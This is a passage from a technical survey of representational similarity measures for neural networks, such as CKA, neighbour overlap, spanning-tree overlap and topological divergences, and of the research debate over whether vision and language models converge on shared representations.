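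A less detailed relation among data points, such as which ones are neighbours, may be the better one to compare. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) considers the hypothesis that the exact geometry of a brain area or a network layer varies between people or training runs, while its neighbourhood structure is more stable. If so, comparing all distances would mix incidental differences with the ones that matter. The loss kernel relates inputs without using distances between activations, by comparing how their losses vary.

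Some similarity scores compare how two representations rank the distances between inputs. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) test, for every three inputs, whether A is closer to B than to C. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of these comparisons that come out the same in both representations. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) uses the same idea to compare models with people. TSI's companion, the Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI), is based on whether A is closer to B than C is to D, so it compares distances that share no input.

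These scores are easy to interpret. A TSI of 0.8 means that 80% of the comparisons agree. If ties are negligible, unrelated representations score ½ on average, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. Soares and colleagues also prove that, for n inputs without ties, the TSI is 1 exactly when neighbour overlap is perfect at every k from 1 to n − 2.

Outliers have little influence on either score. Replacing some activation vectors with arbitrary ones can change TSI by at most the share of triplets that contain a replaced input, which is 0.0003 for one outlier among 10,000 inputs. In a comparable case, a single distant outlier lowered CKA from 1 to about 0.001.

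TSI can miss changes in nearest neighbours because most triplets involve inputs that are far apart. With n inputs, each is the anchor in (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 comparisons, but only n − 2 of these include its nearest neighbour. The swap in the two clusters therefore lowers TSI only to 0.81. With larger clusters, TSI could be close to 1 even if no input kept its nearest neighbour.

### Spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with links of the smallest possible total length. One algorithm builds it by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless a chain of links already connects them. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links. The overlap between two representations is the share of links their trees have in common.

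Shi and colleagues prove that trees lie on a separate branch of the ordering. The order of all distances determines the tree, but the rankings don't, since building the tree requires comparing distances between pairs that share no input. In the near-rectangle, the tree contains both short sides and the shorter of the top and bottom edges, so moving one corner changes the tree.

The tree also doesn't determine the nearest neighbours. When points lie on a line, the tree always links consecutive points. If the points are at −0.5, 0, 1 and 2.1, the nearest neighbour of the point at 0 is the point at −0.5. Moving that neighbour to −10 leaves the tree unchanged, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 0 is then the point at 1.

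The two branches overlap because a minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided all distances differ. If the tree lacked one of these links, adding it would create a loop, and removing the loop's other link at that input would leave a shorter tree. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of the tree, and the remaining links connect the groups that they form.

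Tree overlap provides limited information about global structure. Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, and found that about 88% of the links shared by the two trees were nearest-neighbour links. The other links, called bridges, also matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, so the trees contain some information beyond nearest neighbours. Whether either kind of overlap grows with model size is part of the debate over convergence.

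### When only the distances are stretched

CKA can also be low even when two representations rank the distances between inputs in the same order. For example, four inputs might lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and at 0, 1, 3 and 100 in another. The six distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in the first network and 1, 2, 3, 97, 99 and 100 in the second. The pairs of inputs come in the same order in both lists, so the nearest neighbours and minimum spanning trees also agree, but CKA is 0.86 rather than 1.

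The two examples give opposite results:

| Measure | Two clusters, b and c swapped | 0, 1, 3, 7 against 0, 1, 3, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9996 | 0.86 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 0.84 | 1 |
| TSI | 0.81 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 0.43 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |

(The clusters have several tied distances between them, and the tree overlap assumes that both trees break these ties in the same way.)

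With more inputs and dimensions, stretching can lower CKA much further. Shi and colleagues take inputs whose activation vectors all have length 1 and replace each squared distance D with 2 − 2e^(−βD/2). This function is increasing, so it preserves the order of all distances for any positive β. As β grows, all the distances become nearly equal, and CKA with the original approaches

√(participation ratio / (number of inputs − 1)).

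For a participation ratio of 10 and 1,001 inputs, the limit is 0.1. However, Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved in 2014 that if two dense clouds of points lie in the same low-dimensional space, the order of the distances between their points determines their shape up to rotation, reflection, shifting and scaling. This result does not apply to the stretched representation, because it spreads the inputs over as many dimensions as there are inputs.

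Shi and colleagues use this idea to split a loss of CKA into two parts. Let D_A and D_B be the two tables of squared distances, and write

D_B = φ(D_A) + R.

The function φ is increasing and applies to every distance, so it is a monotone distortion: it changes the sizes of distances but not their order. R is the residual, whatever φ can't explain. If the entries of R are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², then for many inputs

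CKA(A, B) ≈ CKA(D_A, φ(D_A)) / √(1 + σ²/ς²),

where ς² is the average squared entry of the centered table φ(D_A), roughly the spread of the distances. For example, if the distortion alone would give a CKA of 0.9 and σ is half of ς, the score is 0.9/√1.25, or about 0.80.

The two examples are the extremes of this split. The points on the line have only a distortion, and the two clusters have only a residual. In the clusters, both networks have the same set of distances, but some of those distances are between different pairs. The residual is tiny compared with the gap between the clusters, so CKA barely falls, but it is larger than the gaps between near neighbours. Neighbour overlap does not depend on φ, only on how many inputs the residual moves into or out of each neighbourhood.

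The training objective can cause a distortion. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give high similarity to pairs of inputs that belong together, such as two crops of one photo, and low similarity to other pairs. Shi and colleagues study a simplified version with a finite set of inputs. The partner x′ of an input x appears with probability proportional to P(x′) · exp(K\*(x, x′)/t), where P(x′) is how common x′ is, K\* is a fixed table of similarities and t is a constant called the temperature.

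Under several conditions, including one on how often each input occurs, two common objectives provably recover K\* in different forms as the training data grow. A learner trained with InfoNCE, the standard contrastive objective, learns the similarities K\*, while one trained with the spectral contrastive loss learns exp((K\* − 1)/t). If the squared distance between two inputs is D in the first learner, it is therefore 2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))) in the second. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so a fourfold difference shrinks to about a twofold one. Both learners have learned the same relation among the inputs and agree on the order of all distances, but CKA between them tends to a limit below 1.

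Simulations of this model confirmed the prediction but needed a great deal of data. Shi and colleagues checked whether pairs of learners agreed on the order of all 28 distances among eight inputs. None of the 96 pairs agreed with up to 2²⁸ training examples (about 270 million), but 94 did with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion).

Real networks behaved differently. The researchers trained image networks with the same two objectives on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs disagreed even about nearest neighbours. An increasing function removed only about 15% of the mismatch that remained after a straight-line fit between the distances. For the 136 pairs of vision and language models, it explained a further 0.04% to 0.12% of the total mismatch. A low CKA could in principle come from a harmless stretch, but in these models the two representations mostly disagree about which distances are larger. (The straight-line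 fit can add a constant to all squared distances, which changes standard CKA but not debiased CKA.)

### Kernels built from neighbours

If large distances dominate CKA, one remedy is to discard them. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, start from the idea that data often lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within a much larger space. Two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve, so only short straight-line distances reliably match distances along the surface.

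Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), replaces the Gram matrix with a table of neighbour weights:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each input and set all other entries in its row to zero.
2. Give each neighbour a weight that shrinks with its distance beyond the closest neighbour. Choose the rate of shrinking separately for each input, so that every row adds up to the same total, s.
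3. Subtract the average from each row and take the cosine between the two tables.

The weights come from UMAP, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Because all rows have the same total, the cosine simplifies to

MKA = (⟨K, L⟩ − s²) / √( (⟨K, K⟩ − s²) · (⟨L, L⟩ − s²) ),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. A product is nonzero only if both networks list the same neighbour for the same input, so MKA is essentially a weighted neighbour overlap. An outlier can't dominate, since its row has the same total as any other.

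Islam and colleagues tested MKA on shapes with a known relationship. In one test, 500 points on five concentric rings were merged ring by ring into a single ring. Similarity to the original should fall at each step. CKA with the usual bandwidth and SVCCA failed to track the merging, while MKA ranked the steps correctly for every k. In another test, which resembles the subset translation of Davari and colleagues, two clouds of points moved apart. CKA fell as the distance grew, while MKA settled at a higher, constant value.

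The usual CKA map of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 had the bright block of similar layers, but in the MKA map the block was faint and disappeared in the later layers. This fits the explanation by Nguyen and colleagues that a few extreme images cause the block.

MKA's constant value in the moving-clouds test also shows a limitation, because MKA can miss changes in the distance between clusters. In the two-cluster example with k = 3, every neighbour lies within an input's own cluster, so moving the clusters from ±10 to ±1,000 in one network would leave MKA unchanged. Islam and colleagues regard this as correct because they want a measure of topology, but a researcher who cares about how strongly a network separates two classes would need to detect the move. MKA also works at a single scale, set by k. On ReSi, a benchmark of six tests for similarity measures, MKA had the best typical rank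 for image models, but CKA was clearly better for language models.

### Random walks over the inputs

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, look for structure at several scales using diffusion geometry, which describes data by how a random walk moves between the points. They first turn the centered Gram matrix, K, into a table of probabilities:

P = 11ᵀ/n + αK.

The first term gives every input the same probability, 1/n, and the second raises the probability of moving to similar inputs and lowers it for dissimilar ones. The constant α is small enough that no probability is negative. Centering P recovers K up to scale, so CKA computed from P is identical to ordinary CKA. Multi-scale CKA compares the two networks using Pᵗ, which contains the probabilities of getting from one input to another in t steps.

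The formula has a simple consequence for what this measure can detect. The rows and columns of K add up to zero, so all mixed products vanish and

Pᵗ = 11ᵀ/n + αᵗKᵗ.

Multi-scale CKA is therefore ordinary CKA with every variance λᵢ raised to the power t. Longer walks give even more weight to the largest components, so the comparison becomes coarser and multi-scale CKA is unsuitable for finding differences among near neighbours. In the two-cluster example, two steps raise the score from 0.9996 to 0.9999997.

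Combining layers is more promising. Khandaita and Gerken multiply the tables P of several layers in one network, a method they call alternating diffusion, and compare the product with another network's. A step in the combined walk has a high probability only if a chain of similar inputs runs through all the layers, so patterns that appear in just one layer tend to weaken.

They tested both ideas on ReSi with networks that differed only in their random seeds. For each type of network, they correlated similarity with differences in behaviour across 45 pairs. The rank correlation with differences in the outputs of SmolLM2, a small language model, rose from 0.52 with ordinary CKA to 0.66 with the multi-layer version. For differences in accuracy, it rose from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT, an older language model, but fell from 0.36 to 0.17 for ResNet-18. Results were mixed for networks that process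 graphs.

These results depend on which layers are used. Layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for outputs. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which choice is right could pick a favourable one by accident. The theory behind alternating diffusion also assumes that each view of the data has its own independent noise, but each layer of a network is computed from the one before. Multiplying the tables from too many layers removes most of the information, because the product approaches a table in which all probabilities are equal.

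### Loops and other relations of many points

CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap all compare representations one pair of inputs at a time, but some structure, such as whether the inputs form a closed loop, belongs to the whole group. Suppose one network places 100 hues around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. Another places them 3 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of 63 degrees between the first and last. CKA is about 0.93, and neighbour overlap with k = 10 is 0.97, since only the hues near the gap lose neighbours. A researcher could not tell from either score that the second network's circle is open.

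Topological methods test for such features directly. They link all inputs that are closer together than some threshold. As the threshold rises, separate groups merge, loops close and later fill in, and hollow spaces (voids) appear and disappear. Each feature is drawn as a bar from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it disappears. In the hue example, the loop closes at a threshold of 0.06 in the first network but only at about 1.0 in the second.

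Representation topology divergence (RTD), which Serguei Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the topological features of two networks' representations. It builds a combined table in which the distance between two inputs is the smaller of their distances in the two networks. It measures how much later each feature forms in one network than in the combined table, and adds up these delays. The result depends on which network comes first, so RTD averages the results for both orders. The calculation is slow for large samples.

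A faster version, RTD-lite, considers only how groups merge, so it is practical for large samples but cannot detect loops. It equals the total length of one network's spanning tree minus the total length of the spanning tree for the combined table.

*Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that RTD between a network in training and its final version fell as training went on. RTD between trained models also correlated well with how often their predictions differed, though this link needs more experiments, according to the survey. Islam and colleagues found that RTD tracked the merging rings well but, like CKA, failed when two clouds moved apart.

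*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) identifies several weaknesses in RTD. It has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs and the scale of the distances. A few pairs of inputs can account for much of the total, and the values in the two directions can differ widely. The four points on a line show most of these weaknesses. The spanning trees for 0, 1, 3, 7 and for 0, 1, 3, 100 have lengths 7 and 100, and the tree for the combined table has length 7. Without rescaling, RTD-lite is therefore 0 in one direction and 93 in the other, and the 93 comes entirely from the last point. In practice, researchers first divide the distances by a high quantile, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

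Wang and Hu propose two replacements. Symmetric RTD compares the combined table with a second one that takes the larger of each pair of distances, so it needs only one calculation and gives the same result whichever network comes first. Normalized topological similarity (NTS) is the rank correlation between the orders in which groups merge in the two networks, and lies between −1 and 1. Wang and Hu report that their measures detected functional changes in image networks that geometric measures missed, and showed which language models derive from which. But NTS follows only the merging of groups, so it can't detect a broken loop. It also uses only the order of the merges, so it gives the four points on a line a perfect score.

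### Scores for single inputs

These measures usually summarize the whole sample in a single number. A neighbour overlap of 0.5 could mean that every input keeps half of its neighbours, or that half of the inputs keep all of them and the rest keep none. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, although only in the second could a researcher identify particular inputs on which the networks disagree.

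Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, give each input its own score. Their measure, pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), is the cosine between input i's row in one network's Gram matrix and its row in the other's:

PNKA(i) = Kᵢ · Lᵢ / ( ‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖ ).

The numerator of CKA is the sum of these dot products over all inputs, so CKA combines the PNKA scores with weights of ‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖. Inputs far from the average have long rows, so they count the most. A plain average of PNKA gives every input the same weight, and Kolling and colleagues found that it is usually close to CKA.

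Researchers trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and compared the layer before the output on 10,000 test photos. CKA between such networks is typically above 0.9, and most photos also scored high on PNKA, which measures similarity for each input separately. But an average of 710 photos, about 7%, scored below 0.85. The two networks' predictions disagreed most on these photos, and the networks misclassified most of them. A high average can hide a small group of inputs for which the networks behave differently. The cutoff of 0.85 is arbitrary, and low scores don't show why the networks disagree.

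Inputs with higher PNKA also shared more of their nearest neighbours, which Kolling and colleagues take as support for the measure. That link can fail when a few directions dominate, because PNKA, like CKA, weights directions by variance. In the two-cluster example, all eight inputs have a PNKA of 0.9996, even though each has a new nearest neighbour. Counting shared neighbours separately for each input would reveal the change. In each cluster, at k = 2, a and d keep both neighbours, while b and c keep only one.

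## Whether different models converge on the same representation

Researchers disagree about whether AI models come to represent the world in the same way as one another as they become more capable, even when one model has seen only pictures and another only text. The answer has depended on which similarity measure they used. Since 2024, they have drawn at least four different conclusions, largely from the same models and the same 1,024 captioned images.

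### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if they differ in training objective, data and modality (the type of data, such as images or text). The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. Under the hypothesis, photos and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a model that learned enough from either would arrive at the same underlying structure.

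The main evidence came from 1,024 images and their captions in WIT, a dataset taken from Wikipedia. Vision models received the images and language models received the captions, so each row of the activation matrices corresponded to one image-caption pair. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues calculated neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest value. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models, but CKA showed only a weak trend.

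The overlap itself was low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model. On average, the two models share 1.35 of an image's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

The hypothesis is also much stronger than anything neighbour overlap can show. Huh and colleagues support it with a theoretical analysis of idealized learners. Shi and colleagues point out that these learners would match in every distance between inputs, not only in which inputs are close.

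*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the wording of the claim. The "reality" in the theoretical analysis is a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection doesn't affect the experiments, which only test whether models become more similar to one another.

### The CKA trend after correcting for chance

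Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 captioned images, using all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each measure, they took the highest score over all layer pairs and correlated it with the language models' performance ranking. They did this for both raw scores and scores calibrated by shuffling.

| Measure | Correlation with ranking, raw | Correlation with ranking, calibrated |
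|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They concluded that the apparent convergence in overall geometry was largely an effect of larger models being wider and deeper. Because the trend in neighbour overlap persisted, they proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mostly on short distances, showed no similarity after calibration. The models therefore seemed to place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances.

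Video models gave similar results. Calibrated CKA between language models and four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, showed no trend with capability. Neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest video models.

Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis, since two models with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 remains, but it was calculated across several families of language models, so it mixes differences between families with the effect of model size.

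Shi and colleagues analyzed four families of language models separately: BLOOMZ, LLaMA-1, OpenLLaMA and Pythia. Within each family, they calculated the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with each of the 17 vision models, then averaged the 17 correlations. An average of 1 means that CKA increased with every step in size for every vision model.

| Language models | Highest layer pair, raw | Highest layer pair, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
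|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (5 sizes) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (3 sizes) | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3 sizes) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia (7 sizes) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

After calibration, the highest CKA score no longer rose with model size for BLOOMZ, and it fell with size for LLaMA-1. But calibrated CKA between layers chosen in advance rose with size in every model family. Shi and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether models converge in overall geometry. Calibration hardly changed the trends in neighbour overlap.

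The reversal occurs because the calibration threshold closely follows the highest chance baseline among all layer pairs, which rises with the participation ratio. Between the 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 models, the highest raw CKA rose by 0.014 but the threshold rose by 0.033, so the calibrated score fell. In Pythia, the raw score rose more than the threshold, so the upward trend remained after calibration. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would reduce the Pythia trend by at least 0.10, but it reduced it by only 0.03.

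There is a good argument against calibrating the maximum score for BLOOMZ. The highest baselines were mostly in the first two layers of the language models, while the highest scores came mostly from near the end. The procedure therefore penalized late layers for a chance effect in early ones. Subtracting the threshold of the highest-scoring layer pair instead gave a trend of 0.76.

The argument is weaker for LLaMA-1, where the highest scores and the highest baselines both occur in late layers. After subtracting the threshold for the highest-scoring layer pair, the trend was −0.91. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the upward trend, but the result was −0.88. Even with debiased CKA, which has a chance baseline of zero, the trend in the highest score was −0.38. The rise in LLaMA-1's highest raw CKA therefore looks like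 a chance effect, as Gröger and colleagues argued, although similarity between the middle layers and between the last layers increased.

None of the LLaMA-1 trends is statistically significant. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend has a one-sided p-value of 1/6. The larger LLaMA-1 models are also deeper and wider, so the effects of size, depth and width can't be separated.

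A trend based on ranks also doesn't show how large the change is. Any convergence in the middle layers of BLOOMZ was very slow. As the number of parameters grew almost thirteenfold, CKA minus its chance level stayed between 0.113 and 0.130, and neighbour overlap, corrected in the same way, stayed between 0.034 and 0.041.

Even the direction of these trends depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Most of these comparisons follow Huh and colleagues in clipping large activations to a maximum value and then scaling each activation vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Clipping may matter so much because language models often have a few extremely large activations. Neighbour overlap is less sensitive to chance than CKA, but it still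 depends on how the activations are prepared.

### Neighbours in larger collections

With only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. For a photo of a car, the nearest neighbour in both models might be the only other car in the collection. With millions of images, the vision model can match the photo to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are sensible matches.

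Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for the neighbours of the original 1,024 items in much larger collections. Overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1, when the collection grew to 15 million captioned images. Overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed at 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so only comparisons across modalities lost nearly all their overlap.

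An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would produce in a collection of that size. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a small overlap far above chance is evidence of partial similarity, not convergence.

When Koepke and colleagues set k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection, overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 items, so agreement at this scale reflects broad categories. The original test also used about 1% (10 neighbours out of 1,024). Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are coarse. With a million items, the advantage of stronger language models also disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection.

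They also checked whether the original trend continues in newer models. They compared 55 language models with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 items, fitted a line relating capability to overlap in the models from the original study, and used it to predict the overlap of newer ones. When they measured capability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted worse than the newer models' average. With two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, it explained 30% and 49% of the variation. Whether the trend has stopped therefore depends partly on how capability is measured. They kept the vision model fixed, but found the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

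Part of the gap between vision and language models could come from the data. Researchers usually pair each image with one caption, though many would fit. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per image or more images per caption, overlap fell. They regard this as a flaw in the test, not as evidence about the models. Short captions also leave out much of what an image shows. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photos. Longer captions made the vision and language models more similar, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

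The remaining gap looks small with CKA and large with RSA. The similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of the similarity between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% with RSA. A researcher who used only CKA might conclude that modality hardly matters.

CKA emphasizes directions of large variance, which explains the difference. In one analysis, the three largest components carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and RSA computed on those components alone was 0.75. Adding the smaller components lowered RSA to 0.55. The smaller components also brought each truncated representation closer to the full one, so they were not just noise.

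Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this less well. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of RSA between vision models. The proportion was similar for class averages, where RSA was 0.79 across modalities and at least 0.94 between vision models. By this relative measure, the details within a class did not match much worse than the broad layout.

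Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly due to scale. With more items and the same k, the nearest neighbours are closer, so the test measures agreement on finer distinctions. In samples from COCO, a collection of captioned photos of everyday scenes, overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 photos to 0.0085 with 16,384. Each doubling of the sample cut this overlap by about a third, compared with the half expected for unrelated models. The drop per doubling was about 14% for two vision models and less than 1% for two copies of a Pythia model trained from different random seeds.

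Overlap hardly changed when k was a fixed share of the sample, at least for k = 10 and above. The researchers confirmed this in a test whose predictions and criteria they had preregistered. It paired five vision models with three sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector.

This explains why scores from collections of different sizes are not comparable, but it doesn't make the models more similar at fine scales. Two identical representations would keep an overlap of 1 at any scale, and the Pythia copies came close to that. The faster decline between vision and language models therefore supports Koepke and colleagues' main point.

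Shi and colleagues also propose a theory of the decline, based on how many neighbours in one model fall outside the neighbourhood in the other. They planned to test whether it predicts overlap on new samples, but every method of estimating the quantities it needs failed a preliminary check on artificial data, so they didn't run the test. In an informal comparison, the theory predicted that each doubling would cut the overlap between vision and language models by about 15%, less than half the actual decline.

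Overlap also depends on which layer is used. Most of the COCO results used the middle layers of the vision models. With 1,024 photos and k = 10, switching to the last layer raised the typical overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144. Overlap still declined as the sample grew, but by about a quarter per doubling.

### Shared links and their lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian hypothesis for a different reason. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one of them shows a trend, either difference could be responsible.

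To separate the two, they added a measure that is global but ignores distances: the share of links that two minimum spanning trees have in common. They used the same 204 pairs of models and 1,024 items, and calibrated the highest scores as Gröger and colleagues did. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both neighbour overlap and tree overlap. Both measures generally increased with model size, and their rank correlation across the pairs was 0.968.

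They then required the shared links to have similar lengths too. Each shared link between inputs i and j counted with a weight of

exp( −|log d_A(i, j) − log d_B(i, j)| / τ ),

where d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1, but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

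| τ | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ can only lower the weights. You and colleagues therefore emphasise the trend with model size more, which flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. They found the same pattern with another definition of distance, based on the local shape of the data, and with 143 pairs of video and language models. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

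However, the strictest tests require extreme precision. The 85.6% that remains at τ = 1 corresponds to a typical mismatch of roughly 17% in length, if calibration doesn't distort the figure much. That is fairly close agreement, although this may be partly because distances in high-dimensional data often vary little. The results don't show that the distances of shared links are unrelated.

Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap shows global convergence, since about 88% of the shared links only connect an input to its nearest neighbour. Tree overlap therefore correlates highly with neighbour overlap partly by construction. However, these links also make up about 85% of each tree, so they are only slightly more common among the shared links than in the trees overall.

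The better test is whether the remaining links, called bridges, match more often in larger models. In the last layers of BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found an upward trend of 0.57, with a p-value of 0.058 before correcting for multiple tests and 0.23 after. On the original 1,024 items, the trend was 0.72 with an uncorrected p-value of 0.017. Without the correction, their rule would have classified this result as genuine global convergence. In the middle layers, the trend was slightly negative. A typical pair of models shared only about 5 to 11 bridges, too few to confirm or rule out a global trend.

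### Two training runs of the same model

Two training runs of the same model may still represent inputs at different distances from each other, even when trained on more data. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. The second matrix can undo any invertible linear transformation of the compressed representation, so the training data alone don't determine the distances between compressed inputs.

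Under idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the initial weights provably determine how much the representation is stretched. In one experiment, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, regardless of the number of training examples. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, at least 47 of the 48 pairs reached it when there were at least 4,096 training examples.

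The theory was less successful for image networks with two extra linear layers at the end. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs trained on 250,000 images again agreed. Shi and colleagues had predicted that runs without weight decay would not reliably agree on nearest neighbours, but all 96 pairs did, though they needed to share only about 16% of neighbours to count as agreeing. The theory also predicted that starting from small weights would work about as well as weight decay, but only 82 of 96 pairs agreed on distances.

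A low CKA can therefore reflect a training setting or the initial weights instead of a difference in what the models have learned.

### Facts and criteria

Much of the dispute is about what counts as convergence, and more measurements won't settle that. The studies agree that vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance, and Shi and colleagues also reproduced the decline that Koepke and colleagues found in larger collections. But to call this convergence, Koepke and colleagues require agreement on fine detail, Gröger and colleagues require shared neighbours, and You and colleagues accept shared links without shared distances.

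Shi and colleagues point to a similar conflict among models that predict the forces between atoms. Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues found strong similarity between two such models when they averaged activations over each structure. Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap between neighbours. Both results could be correct, because one concerns whole structures and the other individual atoms.

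Other disagreements are about the measurements themselves. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. Shi and colleagues, using 136 pairs of models, found a smaller drop, from 0.49 to 0.43, and under their preregistered rule the Aristotelian pattern was absent. When they added more models, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.40, but this result was too uncertain to show whether the pattern was present. The two groups used the same estimator for debiased CKA, yet their results differ even more. Gröger and colleagues report a drop from 0.65 to −0.01, and Shi and colleagues report one from 0.37 to 0.36. Shi and colleagues lacked the largest LLaMA model, but they don't know whether that explains the difference.

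Their data did reproduce the Aristotelian pattern in one case, when they varied the size of the vision models instead and compared last layers. CKA minus its chance level then had a trend of −0.04, while neighbour overlap had a trend of 0.71.

Whether larger models agree more on fine detail is also a factual question. Koepke and colleagues found no such trend in a collection of a million items, but the other studies measured trends only on small collections. Most of the evidence comes from language models released around 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. A convincing test would use recent models of several sizes, a large collection and a range of values for k. It would also fix the choice of layers and the preparation of the activations in advance.

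*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between activations don't determine what a representation is about. If an activation pattern appears for both dogs and wolves, it could represent "dog", with wolves as errors, or "dog or wolf". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Two models could group the same inputs together without either grouping having a clear meaning, so the paper recommends studying how a model uses its representations in a task.

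### Moving tools between models

If different models converge on the same representation, researchers might be able to build a tool for one model and use it on another. To transfer a probe, they usually run both models on the same texts, fit a linear map from the second model's activations to the first's, and apply the first model's probe to the mapped activations.

CKA does not reliably predict whether a probe trained on one model will work on another when a linear map is used to translate between their representations. CKA can be low even when a perfect linear map exists, and it can be close to 1 when the second model lacks a feature that the probe needs.

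In an informal experiment with small language models, probes transferred better between models with more similar representations. A probe for detecting sports news was 97% accurate when transferred from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 98.6% for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Debiased CKA between the two models was as high as 0.9. It was at most about 0.2 between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from different companies. When transferred between those models, the sports probe was 71% accurate, and a probe for positive or negative sentiment did no better than guessing. The experiment included only one pair of models from different families, so it doesn't establish how much similarity a probe needs to transfer.

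Linear maps can also connect models of different modalities. In work from 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues trained one from vision models into language models. Koepke and colleagues, who cite this work, caution that many results of this kind come from restricted settings and don't extend to large, realistic collections.

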